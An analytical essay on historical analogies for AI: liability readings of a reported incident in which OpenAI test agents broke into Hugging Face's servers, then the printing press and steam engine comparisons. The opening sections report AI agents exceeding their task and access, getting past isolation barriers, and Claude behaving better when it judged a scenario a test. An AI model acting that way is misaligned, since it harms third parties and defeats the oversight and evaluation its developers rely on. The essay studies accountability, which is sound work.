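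Others put more weight on carelessness. Before the detailed reports came out, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that there was no rogue agent. He wrote that systems in such a test are meant to get around restrictions, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. METR's account undermines his claim about the test, because the instructions limited the agent to one weakness in one program, but the evidence of missed warnings supports his charge of sloppiness. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers found the attack easy to notice and its techniques old, and thought that someone should have stopped it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

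The economist Christian Catalini blames the race between AI companies, in which security slows the work firms most want to finish. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes him as saying that "the model did not want to escape". He was answering the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents as civilisations that rose and fell. Catalini thinks such language directs attention to the wrong problem, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth fears it will lead people to believe agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. Patel replied that nobody can make sense of the behaviour without words like "intention". Under Dennett's stance, both sides can be partly right, because these words can be useful for prediction without implying that the agents felt anything or that OpenAI is less to blame.

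Perrow and Catalini fit together less well than they first seem to, because Perrow was writing about accidents that happen even under flawless management. In July, OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought in much of its other work but had not extended this to the test. People also had weeks to act on what they had seen, so the system was hardly tightly coupled. It was complex, since nobody had planned for agents with separate tasks to find one another, but much of the harm looks like the result of ordinary mistakes that the company could have avoided.

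### What each reading predicts about the next incident

If training gave the agents aims that nobody chose, the next incident could happen outside a test. The same tendencies should appear in models that people use for ordinary work, even with safeguards on. Agents would overstep to help one another or to gain access their task did not require, and the consequences would get worse as models improved, even at careful companies. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is some evidence for this, since people already use that model for ordinary work, although its filters against hacking were off during the test. METR's remark that agents from other companies have also set up their own message boards is further evidence.

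If the cause was avoidable carelessness, the next incidents should happen where people run capable agents with poor isolation and little monitoring, and companies that apply the known remedies should have few. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Perrow's own theory, however, predicts that unforeseen accidents will happen even after the remedies are in place, and sometimes because of them, since every new safeguard is another part that can interact with the others.

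The clearest comparison would keep every safeguard on and give an agent a task it can complete, with an easy way to stop and say so if it cannot. Carelessness would be a poor explanation if agents often overstepped under those conditions, but if they almost never did, there would be little reason to say they have aims of their own. OpenAI has begun training its models to stop safely when a task is broken, which should make the comparison easier. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it, which could take weeks or months. METR did not investigate this during its six days at OpenAI.

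### Who answers for the harm

The software is not liable for the harm under either reading, because a model has no money to pay damages and punishing it would compensate nobody. Chan and colleagues insisted that calling a system agentic must not shift responsibility away from people. OpenAI is responsible for the July incident under both readings, because it built the models, wrote the loop, set the permissions and started the test. The readings differ in what a victim should have to prove.

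If the cause was carelessness, ordinary negligence law fits. A court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, and the reduced safeguards and missed warnings would count against it. Catalini would also look at those who set the company's incentives. Perrow similarly criticized inquiries that blame the operators on duty and ignore the people who decided to build the plant.

If agents can acquire harmful aims in spite of reasonable care, or if accidents are inevitable, as Perrow thought, a victim might be unable to prove negligence and would get no compensation. English and American law have long dealt with a similar problem by holding anyone who keeps a bear liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. The Next Web compares the agents to a bear, and a similar rule would make companies pay for the risk of running them without anyone having to establish what the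 agents' aims were.

Criminal law is harder to apply. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Nate Soares, who heads an organisation concerned with the risks of AI, called the attack "GPT's first felony". A jury convicted Morris in 1990, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because he had meant to enter computers without permission, even if he had not meant to damage them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. The only record of such an intention is in the transcripts of the agents, which a court cannot convict.

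Responsibility is also harder to assign when different companies build the model and run the agent. Osmond and Jego imagine a firm that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and gives it access to a live database. The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider of a system and its deployer, and they argue that this division doesn't work here because the firm has changed what the system can do. Under their view of agency, responsibility would fall on the firm, which wrote the loop and granted the access. But if the model's training had given it a tendency to overstep, the developer would share the blame and might be the only party with records showing where the tendency came from.

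## Where the printing press comparison holds and where it misleads

Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, credits Gutenberg's press with helping to produce modern science, newspapers, nation states, the Reformation and the religious wars that followed it. In October 2026 he counted nineteen new technologies, including AI, that he thinks deserve comparison with the press. The press had so many effects that the comparison can support almost any forecast, depending on which effect people have in mind.

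People who call AI a new printing press usually mean that it makes text cheaper, gives more people access to knowledge, weakens the authorities who used to control it, or will bring disorder before benefits. The press did some of these things much more directly than others.

### How printing spread and what it did for cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) counts 205 European cities where printers had set up presses by 1500, though 40 of the 100 largest cities still had none. Sidley gives 250 to 280 towns, perhaps partly because Dittmar's list leaves out monasteries, and puts total output by 1500 at about 20 million volumes. That total is plausible, since a British Library catalogue lists nearly 28,000 editions from those fifty years, which would mean about 700 copies of each. This is within the range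 of 200 to 1,000 copies that *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (Eisenstein, 1968) gives for an average early edition.

Before printing, a hard-working copyist needed almost a year to copy two books. Eisenstein cites a count of 268 printers in Venice who produced two million volumes in about twenty years, or more than 370 per printer each year. A "printer" here often meant a workshop with several workers, so output per person rose by less than these figures suggest. Book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500 and then much more slowly. On one Dutch estimate, they took the next three centuries to halve again.

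Economists have found no sign of the press in national figures for productivity or income, so Dittmar looked at cities. Cities that had presses before 1500 had grown no faster than similar cities in the previous century, but they grew about 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600. Printers might have picked places that were about to grow anyway, so he also looked at each city's distance from Mainz. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret that Gutenberg's apprentices, and their own apprentices, carried outwards from Mainz, so nearer cities were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz had not predicted growth before printing, but it did afterwards. Using distance, he estimates the advantage at 78 percentage points over the century, though the margin of error reaches almost to zero.

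Most of the gain went to ports. Those with early presses had a very large advantage, although there were only 16 of them in this comparison. In other cities, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Dittmar attributes the difference to the hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals that printers produced, which taught people to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts. These skills were most useful in ports. The benefits also stayed close to the presses, because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and transporting them about 360 kilometres added a fifth to their price. Language models reach every place with an internet connection at once, so early adopters today have less reason to expect a local head start. But cheap text will quite likely again do most for people who already have a profitable use for it.

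### Cheaper text

Printing made additional copies cheaper, but somebody still had to write the text and set it in type. Suppose typesetting a pamphlet costs 100 coins and each copy costs one more, while a scribe charges 20 coins a copy. If only five copies are printed, they cost 21 coins each, so the scribe is cheaper. If a thousand are printed, they cost 1.10 coins each. Printers therefore needed texts that many people wanted. A language model can write a new text at very little cost, so a text can be worth producing for a single reader.

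This difference affects the hope that abundant text will help people find errors, as it did after Gutenberg. In Eisenstein's account, printing helped because a scholar could own many books and compare them, and because scholars in different places could study the same book. She gives the example of printers who reissued medieval world maps and the outdated maps of Ptolemy, a second-century geographer, though sailors had better charts that few other people had seen. Readers who saw the contradictions had a reason to resolve them.

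A language model can help readers compare sources if someone asks it to set out where they disagree. If it combines the sources into one smooth answer, the reader never sees the contradictions. It also does less than print did to bring many readers to the same text, because two people who ask the same question usually get different wording and sometimes different claims. So AI makes text easier to produce, but the forecast improvement in knowledge doesn't automatically follow.

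### Wider access

The first people to benefit from printing were those who could already read, and they were not always rich. Eisenstein notes that booksellers in fifteenth-century England served bakers as well as knights, while many nobles could not read at all. Dittmar describes Thomas Platter, who was born in 1499 and wandered across Europe penniless before starting school at 18. He later made ropes in Zurich to pay for his books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a professor and printer. At one school he had known, nine lecturers taught in the same room at once. None of them had a printed book, so they had to dictate each text before explaining it.

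Language models lower a different barrier than the printing press did, by making texts easier to understand. A tenant who can't follow a lease can ask a model to explain it in plain words or in another language. *Why AI Is Not the New Printing Press*, an essay on AI in education, argues that this ease is a loss, because working through a difficult book trains patience and attention.

The essay offers no evidence that chatbot users lose these qualities. Printers also made reading easier when, from the 1480s, they competed for buyers by adding tables of contents, running heads and cross-references. But buyers still had to read the book, whereas a student can now use a chatbot to produce an essay on Dante without opening the *Inferno*. Students have long been tempted to read printed summaries instead of the book, though those summaries could not answer the particular question a teacher had set.

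Of the four meanings, wider access holds up best. However, AI gives people access to answers more than to the works those answers came from, while printing gave early readers the works themselves.

### Whether the press weakened authorities

The Church was one of the first customers of Gutenberg's press. The Brookings account omits this and describes the press as releasing information that priests and rulers had kept to themselves. Gutenberg's workshop printed indulgences, certificates by which the Church reduced the punishment due for sins. The first known piece of printing in England is also an indulgence, which William Caxton printed for an abbot in 1476. Dittmar adds in *Information technology and economic change*, a short summary of his research, that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist the new trade. This lack of resistance also weakens the popular story that people feared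 the press from the start.

The historian Adrian Johns writes in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* that printers supported government regulation for the first 250 years of printing because it kept their market stable. Where the Church lost authority, as in much of Germany, the press was only one of the causes.

Rulers found early printing hard to supervise because it was spread across so many workshops. *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar, 2013) counts more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 European cities between 1450 and 1600. A full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages, a sum a merchant could lend. Only a few companies can train a leading language model, so a government that wants to influence what models write has far fewer firms to approach. Models that anyone can download are more like the early presses in this respect. If they stay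 nearly as good as the best closed models, AI may weaken authorities, as printing sometimes did. If they fall behind, a few companies could become new authorities.

### Disorder and benefit

In *Nexus*, Harari disputes the claim that printing led directly to modern science. He points out that early presses also spread witch-hunting manuals, especially *The Hammer of the Witches* by the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, which appeared in the 1480s and sold far better than Copernicus's book on the planets. The manual told judges how to identify, question and execute witches. But the worst of the witch trials came roughly a century later. Printing spread the idea, but courts that accepted confessions made under torture carried out the executions, and not every country allowed courts to do this.

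Eisenstein makes a similar point about the occult. Printers published manuals of practical crafts and books of magic at the same time, and few readers could tell good information from bad. One set of writings, attributed to an ancient Egyptian sage called Hermes Trismegistus, went through fifteen editions before 1500. The scholar Isaac Casaubon showed that these texts were written much later than their readers believed, but only in the early seventeenth century. Eisenstein concludes that printing produced "new forms of mystification" along with new forms of enlightenment.

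The economic benefits of printing therefore came alongside the disorder, not after it. The ports with presses did best between 1500 and 1600, when pamphlets were already feeding religious conflict. Many German cities with presses then lost people in the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648. Dittmar suggests that religious conflict, which printing helped to spread, may have cancelled some of the economic gains. In his simplest comparison, the advantage of cities with early presses was 20 percentage points between 1500 and 1600, but only 7 over the three centuries to 1800. We can't infer from this history that a bad decade of AI must be followed by a good one.

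### Did print make books reliable?

Eisenstein developed her argument in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). In a passage quoted on the website A Working Library, she calls the fixity of printed text "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". Scribes made new mistakes whenever they copied a book, so later scholars spent much of their effort recovering what earlier ones had known. Printing preserved a text in many copies, so the next generation could correct and add to it.

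Her best evidence is the errata list, a page telling readers which words are wrong and where. Erasmus could issue one in the sixteenth century, but Jerome could not have done so in the fourth, because every handwritten copy had its own mistakes on its own pages. A famous blunder also supports her case. In 1631 the king's printers left the word "not" out of "Thou shalt not commit adultery" and repeated the error in a great many Bibles, whereas a scribe could not have made one mistake in hundreds of copies at once.

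Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries could not assume a printed text was reliable. Printers saw themselves as craftsmen and felt free to alter an author's words, so an author who cared about the text had to supervise the work. Others printed books without permission, and by about 1525, Johns writes, they were producing Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of Luther's own printers. Careless copies of Galileo's drawings of the moon spread across Europe. Joseph Streater, who worked on Newton's *Principia*, also traded in obscene books and was arrested for it in 1688. In *What's mine is not yours* (2010), Reisz quotes Johns as saying that uniform print runs "didn't exist".

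On this view, people had to create the trust that later readers took for granted. Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a page of notes on the book, describes how the Royal Society of London created that trust in science. When a new book arrived, one or more fellows read it and reported to a meeting, and those who had not read it relied on their judgement. The society could then register a discovery under its discoverer's name, and its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, published reports in a journal. In the book trade, government licensing kept some order until England abandoned it in 1695, and the first copyright law followed in 1710, about 260 years after Gutenberg.

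Stallybrass, a scholar of early books, reports that most specialists think Johns has discredited Eisenstein, but he himself argues that printing was even more revolutionary than she claimed. Anthony Grafton objected in a 1980 review, excerpted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, that Eisenstein played down how stable a handwritten text could be. *Early Modern Herbals and the Book Trade* (2022) finds that Johns confuses plagiarism with piracy and that his notion of a bookseller's "credit" is of limited use.

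Eisenstein and Johns are closer than the dispute suggests. In 1968 Eisenstein had already acknowledged that early printers may have been unable to produce standard editions in the modern sense, and according to Kirkus Reviews, Johns concedes that print gave texts a degree of fixity. The same kind of press produced both careful and faulty editions, so the machine alone did not make a book reliable. But manuscript copies varied too much for a learned society to issue one list of corrections that fitted them all. The press made shared, correctable texts possible, but printers, scholars and lawmakers had to make them reliable.

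Printing did not make knowledge reliable by itself; that took institutions and more than two centuries. The comparison therefore gives no reason to expect language models to make knowledge reliable without similar work. This history also weakens the case of critics who compare chatbots with print at its best. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher describe print as a medium in which scholars could test each other's findings, but people had to build that system of testing around the press.

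### Sites, logics and mechanisms

Qadri and colleagues propose making such comparisons more exact by naming the site (the human activity that the technology changes), the logic by which the technology organises knowledge there, and the mechanism that puts this logic into practice. One technology can have different effects at different sites. The telegraph let newspapers print short reports of distant events within hours, and it made new kinds of speculation possible in commodity markets. The same logic can also work through several mechanisms. A book's index, a library's card catalogue and Google's original method of ranking web pages all direct people to a source.

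They work through two sites, finding information and summarizing a field:

| Site | Technology | Logic | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Index or catalogue | Directs the reader to a source | Page numbers, shelf marks, links |
| Finding information | Language model | Infers a probable answer | Prediction of the next token |
| Summarizing a field | Encyclopaedia | Editors judge what matters | Chosen contributors and edited entries |
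| Summarizing a field | Language model | Favours what is probable given its training | Parameters adjusted on a very large body of text |

Suppose a dog owner wants to know whether foxgloves are poisonous. Using an index, she finds page 212 of a book by a particular vet, where she may also notice a warning about another plant in her garden. A language model tells her that they are, but not whether the answer draws more on a veterinary journal or an internet forum, and she never sees the warning about the other plant. Qadri and colleagues argue that the reader changes from someone who weighs sources into someone who receives a finished answer.

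Language models differ from encyclopaedias in accountability. Denis Diderot and his fellow editors chose what went into their eighteenth-century *Encyclopédie*, and critics could attack those choices. A language model's answer has no such editor. It may also hide disagreement among experts, because the model may give one view in one answer and another in the next, and a person who asks only once sees only one of them.

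The contrast is slightly overstated, because many articles in the *Encyclopédie* were unsigned and most contributors to Wikipedia use pseudonyms. Readers can still hold Wikipedia to account because it records every change and provides a place to object. The companies that train language models also act somewhat like editors when they decide which answers to reward in the later stages of training. They could publish those decisions, but this would not show where a particular sentence came from.

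The framework also separates structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, from contingent ones, which depend on people's choices. The difference matters for policy because a warning label or a better screen design cannot remove a structural consequence. Qadri and colleagues class the loss of sources as structural.

Their leading historical example needs correcting. They treat thousands of identical copies as a structural consequence of the press, but Johns disputes this. Early printers often corrected a page partway through a run and sold the earlier sheets anyway. The press unavoidably made many similar copies cheaply, but how accurate and uniform those copies were depended on people. The example credits the machine with something its users achieved, which is an easy mistake to make in a comparison and the one the framework is meant to prevent.

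### Copying and composing

The main difference is that a printing press copies a text someone has written, while a language model composes a new one for each request. A book usually has an author whom readers can question or blame, and its words stay the same, so people can return to a passage and argue about it. But often only one person ever reads a chatbot's answer.

One reply is that many chatbots now search for documents, put passages from them into the prompt and add links to the answer. Qadri and colleagues think this only partly restores sources, because readers still see the model's rewording first. They go too far in suggesting that the model has already dissolved whatever a citation would point to. The document still exists, and the dog owner can open the vet's page to see whether it supports the answer. But a link shows where she can check a claim, which is not always where the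 model got it, and it helps only if she follows it. Links are also less useful when the answer is a judgement that no single document contains.

Another reply is that the lack of a fixed text is not inherent to AI, since a company can store each answer with its date and model version, and a user can save a copy. Saved answers can also help settle who is responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received wrong information about a discounted fare from the chatbot on the airline's website. He had kept a screenshot, and the tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website. But a private record does not give other readers the same text. If ten thousand people receive slightly different wrong answers, nobody can issue one list of corrections that fits them all. The company can retrain the model, but retraining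 does not alert people who have already acted on a wrong answer.

The history of piracy is the most serious challenge to the contrast, because texts with doubtful authors and unreliable wording have existed since printing began. Some pamphlets were anonymous, and an author's name on a title page did not guarantee that the text was his. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's star catalogue in a form he had not approved. Flamsteed got hold of most of the copies and burned them.

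But people could check a corrupt edition against its source or another version. Flamsteed could compare the printed catalogue with his own observations, and a reader with two versions of Luther's Bible could see where they differed. Pirate printers also needed many buyers for each text, so their errors were public. People can check a language model's summary of a known book in the same way, but when the model composes advice for one person, there may be no original to compare it with and no other reader to notice a mistake. Doubtful authorship has a long history, but print offers no good precedent for text that reaches millions of people in a different version for each.

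### Which inferences survive

The history of printing suggests that making text easier to produce will spread both false and useful ideas, and that the people who can use the text will benefit first. Those gains may be easier to find in particular trades and places than in national figures, where economists have found no effect from the press. Anyone who expects AI to make knowledge more reliable has to say which institutions will do what the Royal Society's readers and registers did. People can start building those institutions while the technology is still changing, but the comparison doesn't show how long this will take.

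The printing press proved beneficial, but that doesn't mean AI will, and the centuries after Gutenberg don't provide a timetable for AI. The history of print also doesn't show that AI will take power away from those who control knowledge. Whether it does depends more on how many companies can build good models.

Readers may correct errors in AI output as they did in print, but only where they share a text. For example, a health service could use a model to draft answers to common questions, have a named doctor check them, and publish them as dated pages that everyone can see. Patients would then have much more to compare and correct than if each of them asked a chatbot privately.

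## Where the steam engine comparison holds and where it misleads

Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, once called the steam engine the closest metaphor for what AI means for humanity. Parmy Olson, the columnist who reported this in about 2024, thinks the comparison has become a cliché. People use it to argue that a machine can be useful long before anyone understands it, that dangerous machines become safe once institutions develop around them, and that a new technology's large economic effects come late. All three happened with steam, but whether they will also happen with AI depends on what caused them.

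### What the builders of steam engines knew

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built his first successful engine in 1712 at a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. People understood this last step because experimenters had shown in the previous century that air has weight and can push with great force. But nobody knew what heat was, or the most work a given amount of coal could do.

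James Watt found the engine's main fault in the 1760s without answering either question. While repairing a model at the University of Glasgow, he measured its steam use and found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which cold water chilled at every stroke. He kept the cylinder hot by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, and patented this design in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that the coal needed for each horsepower fell from about 30 pounds to 12.5. (The paper gives these figures per year, but they fit an hour's work.) Even then, the engine wasted more than 98 per cent of the coal's energy, though nobody could have calculated this at the time.

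In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work heat can do at most. He concluded that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which an engine works. He got this right even though he thought heat was a fluid that passed through the engine without loss. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work and heat can turn into each other, and by 1851 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had combined the two findings into the first and second laws of thermodynamics. In modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

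1 − T₁/T₂

where T₂ is the temperature of the steam and T₁ that of the condenser, both in degrees above absolute zero. Suppose the condenser is at 40 °C, or 313 degrees above absolute zero. Steam at the ordinary boiling point is at 373, so the limit is 16 per cent. Steam at a pressure of 60 pounds per square inch, the highest in Lancashire's textile mills in 1850, is at about 426, which raises the limit to 27 per cent. At 200 pounds, the highest pressure there in 1900, it is 34 per cent.

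The formula explains why high pressure saves coal, and Crafts reports that engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, once they had the explanation. But engineers in Cornwall had been building high-pressure engines since early in the century. Coal was very expensive there, and they could measure how much they saved.

For almost 140 years, people built, sold and improved steam engines without knowing the laws that govern them. This shows that engineers don't need a theory of a machine before they put it to use. It does less to answer Amodei, because the engineers could see and measure every part of an engine. When steam leaked past a piston, they could hear it and replace the packing. Engineers who knew no thermodynamics built wasteful engines but could usually say why one had stopped, whereas AI developers often can't say why a model gave a wrong answer.

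The boiler was closer to a language model in this respect, because people used this sealed iron vessel without being able to see inside it or explain what happened there. Explosions killed thousands of them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), a study of American steamboats, reports that glass tubes for showing the water level became practicable only around 1850. Before that, crews knew that low water and explosions went together, but not why. Many believed that water in the boiler split into oxygen and hydrogen, which then exploded. *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of old trade literature, includes an article from March 1872 that was still refuting the idea that electricity caused the explosions.

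### How boilers became safer

Langlois and colleagues quote an estimate that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Congress first considered a law in 1824, after the boiler of the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour. The proposal failed because the session was nearly over and members had almost no information about boilers, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology.

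In 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society of Philadelphia mechanics and inventors, to investigate boiler explosions. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team proved that water does not split into explosive gas inside a boiler and showed that a boiler can burst without a sudden rise in pressure. It also found that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, whereas engineers had thought the water would turn to steam at once and burst the boiler.

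Few people on the rivers heard about this. Apart from the report's publication in the institute's journal, only 500 copies were printed. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from it, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that popular understanding of boilers dates from then.

Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required an inspection every six months but set no standards for it. The inspector's only income was a five-dollar fee from each boat's owner, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect on safety.

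The second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service. It limited boilers to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test each one every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler tends to split in this test instead of exploding. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case, because crews tampered with valves. It let inspectors license engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months. Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions* reports that inspectors revoked the engineer's licence after the *Ocean Spray* accident.

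The yearly figures that Langlois and colleagues compiled for the western rivers give these averages:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–38 | 29 | 313 |
| 1839–52 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–60 | 2 | 28 |

Boiler explosions became much rarer before any effective law existed. Langlois and colleagues give much of the credit to mechanics, who made many small improvements, such as a separate pump for the boilers. Earlier pumps ran off the main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, and the water level fell while the fire kept burning. This is why most boilers exploded at or near a dock.

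The law of 1852 still seems to have made a large difference. Langlois and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 2.7 times as many explosions between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier pattern had continued. However, the new pumps and gauges were spreading in the same years, and 36 years of data aren't enough to fully separate their effect from the law's.

Disasters continued after the law. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58. Massachusetts introduced binding boiler rules two years later. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up the first edition of its boiler code in 1914, and states gradually wrote it into law. It took 28 years from the first attempt in Congress to pass a law that worked, and about 90 years to produce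 a common code.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

Boilers failed often and in similar ways, so investigators could compare explosions. AI agents also produce many small failures to learn from. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion decisions by the company's own agents in August 2026 and blocked some 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A blocked action is not necessarily dangerous, but if companies shared these records, they could help engineers as accident reports once did.

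Boiler inspectors could also measure and limit the main source of danger, which was pressure. A boiler bursts when the pressure exceeds what the iron can bear, and a gauge shows the pressure. AI has no equivalent measure, because although a government could cap the computation developers use to train a model, the harm an agent can do also depends on its tools and permissions. AI tests also go out of date quickly, whereas boiler inspectors in 1860 could still use the test of 1852. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models reach top scores within months on tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years.

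Ordinary software, like AI, has no equivalent of a pressure gauge. In the 1990s, the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson compared software with early boilers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. For AI agents, the closest practical equivalent of a pressure limit may be a limit on what they can access. That limit works only if the agents can't get past the barrier that enforces it, and OpenAI's agents got past theirs in July 2026.

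An inspector could also learn from a test how a boiler would behave in service, because iron responds to a given pressure in the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, behaved better in a staged scenario partly because it classed the situation as a test. Boilers also stayed much the same from year to year. Langlois and colleagues note that the design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s, so lessons from one boat applied to the next. Most language models share the transformer design, but their capabilities change with each new version.

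The 1838 law failed because its inspectors depended on the owners for their income and had no standard to apply. This is a more direct lesson for AI, because neither problem had anything to do with the physics of steam. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. This would help, but Anthropic would still be choosing to admit them. The 1852 law gave owners no such choice, and the government paid the inspectors.

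The boiler comparison therefore supports the hope that institutions can make AI safer, but not that they will do so automatically or in time. Congress acted only after disasters, each small enough for the country to survive and learn from. Legislators today have one advantage over those of 1824, who had never regulated a machine in this way.

### Why the gains from steam came late

To estimate how much steam added to British productivity, Crafts multiplied the yearly growth in steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to the owners of the engines. He then added the savings from cheaper steam power, and did a similar calculation for railways. The results are in percentage points of growth in output per worker a year:

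| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Even a fast-growing technology adds little to economic growth while it is still a tiny part of the economy. Steam power per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, not much less than the 5.2 per cent of 1850 to 1870. But in the earlier period income from the engines was only 0.1 per cent of national income, so steam added 0.001 × 4.3, or about 0.004 percentage points a year, to growth. In the later period the share was 1.2 per cent, and the same calculation gives 0.06 percentage points.

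Steam's economic effect stayed tiny for so long because steam power was expensive. As late as 1830, water wheels and steam engines each supplied 160,000 horsepower in Britain. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, and in textile mills they became worth their cost only with a boiler design from the early 1840s. Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and its major effect at about 80 years, while his Economic Journal version (Crafts 2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. The two estimates are consistent because the strongest period ran from about 1850 to 1870. His figures leave out any indirect gains to other industries, but he thinks these also came mostly after 1850.

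Electricity had its main effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, but the reason for the delay was different. The economic historian Paul David showed that factory owners had built their factories around a single steam engine, which drove every machine through long shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and half about twenty years later.

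These delays apply to average output, but some people felt the effects much sooner. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how the mechanisation of weaving ruined Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom lived on collapsing wages and worked 18 hours a day. In Britain as a whole, output per worker rose for decades while wages hardly moved. A late effect on national productivity is therefore no reason to expect a late effect on particular occupations.

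### Whether the delay applies to AI

The delay with steam is a poor guide to AI, because its cause is mostly absent in AI's case. The cost of using a language model has fallen quickly, and people can use one on phones and computers they already own. The delay with electricity is more relevant, since firms may also have to reorganise before they gain much from AI.

The evidence so far fits this. Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, but nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and reports that the executives on average expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

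The best measurements come from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40 per cent. Agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work by themselves brought it to 180 per cent. But MIT Sloan reports that developers who used AI started only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. App stores received more new apps, but people's total use of apps did not rise.

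Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean not at all. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

if both count equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity. A is the work done with AI, and H is the human work of design, review and release. When both are 1, output is 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent, and H stays the same, output rises to 1.24. If A becomes infinite, output is still only 1.26. As with Narayanan's sandwich, the gain stays small until people reorganise the rest of the work or AI takes that over too.

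Other evidence suggests that learning also matters. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that generative AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. Experienced programmers received all of the gain, although beginners used AI for more of their code. These figures mostly predate AI agents, so the gain may be larger now.

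Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk published in his newsletter How to Think About Technology. He calls the adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal". In his account, hype leads people to experiment, and a few early adopters show others what is possible. Most people wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use, and they trust their own experience more than the hype. If a tool doesn't work for them, they stop using it. When managers impose a tool on their staff, he counts the managers as the adopters.

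Vinsel gives no figures, and his account would fit almost any product people can choose to use, whether it spreads in five years or fifty. It shows that explaining AI's spread requires no special theory, but not that AI's effects will be ordinary once it has spread. Vinsel claims only that adoption has been normal so far.

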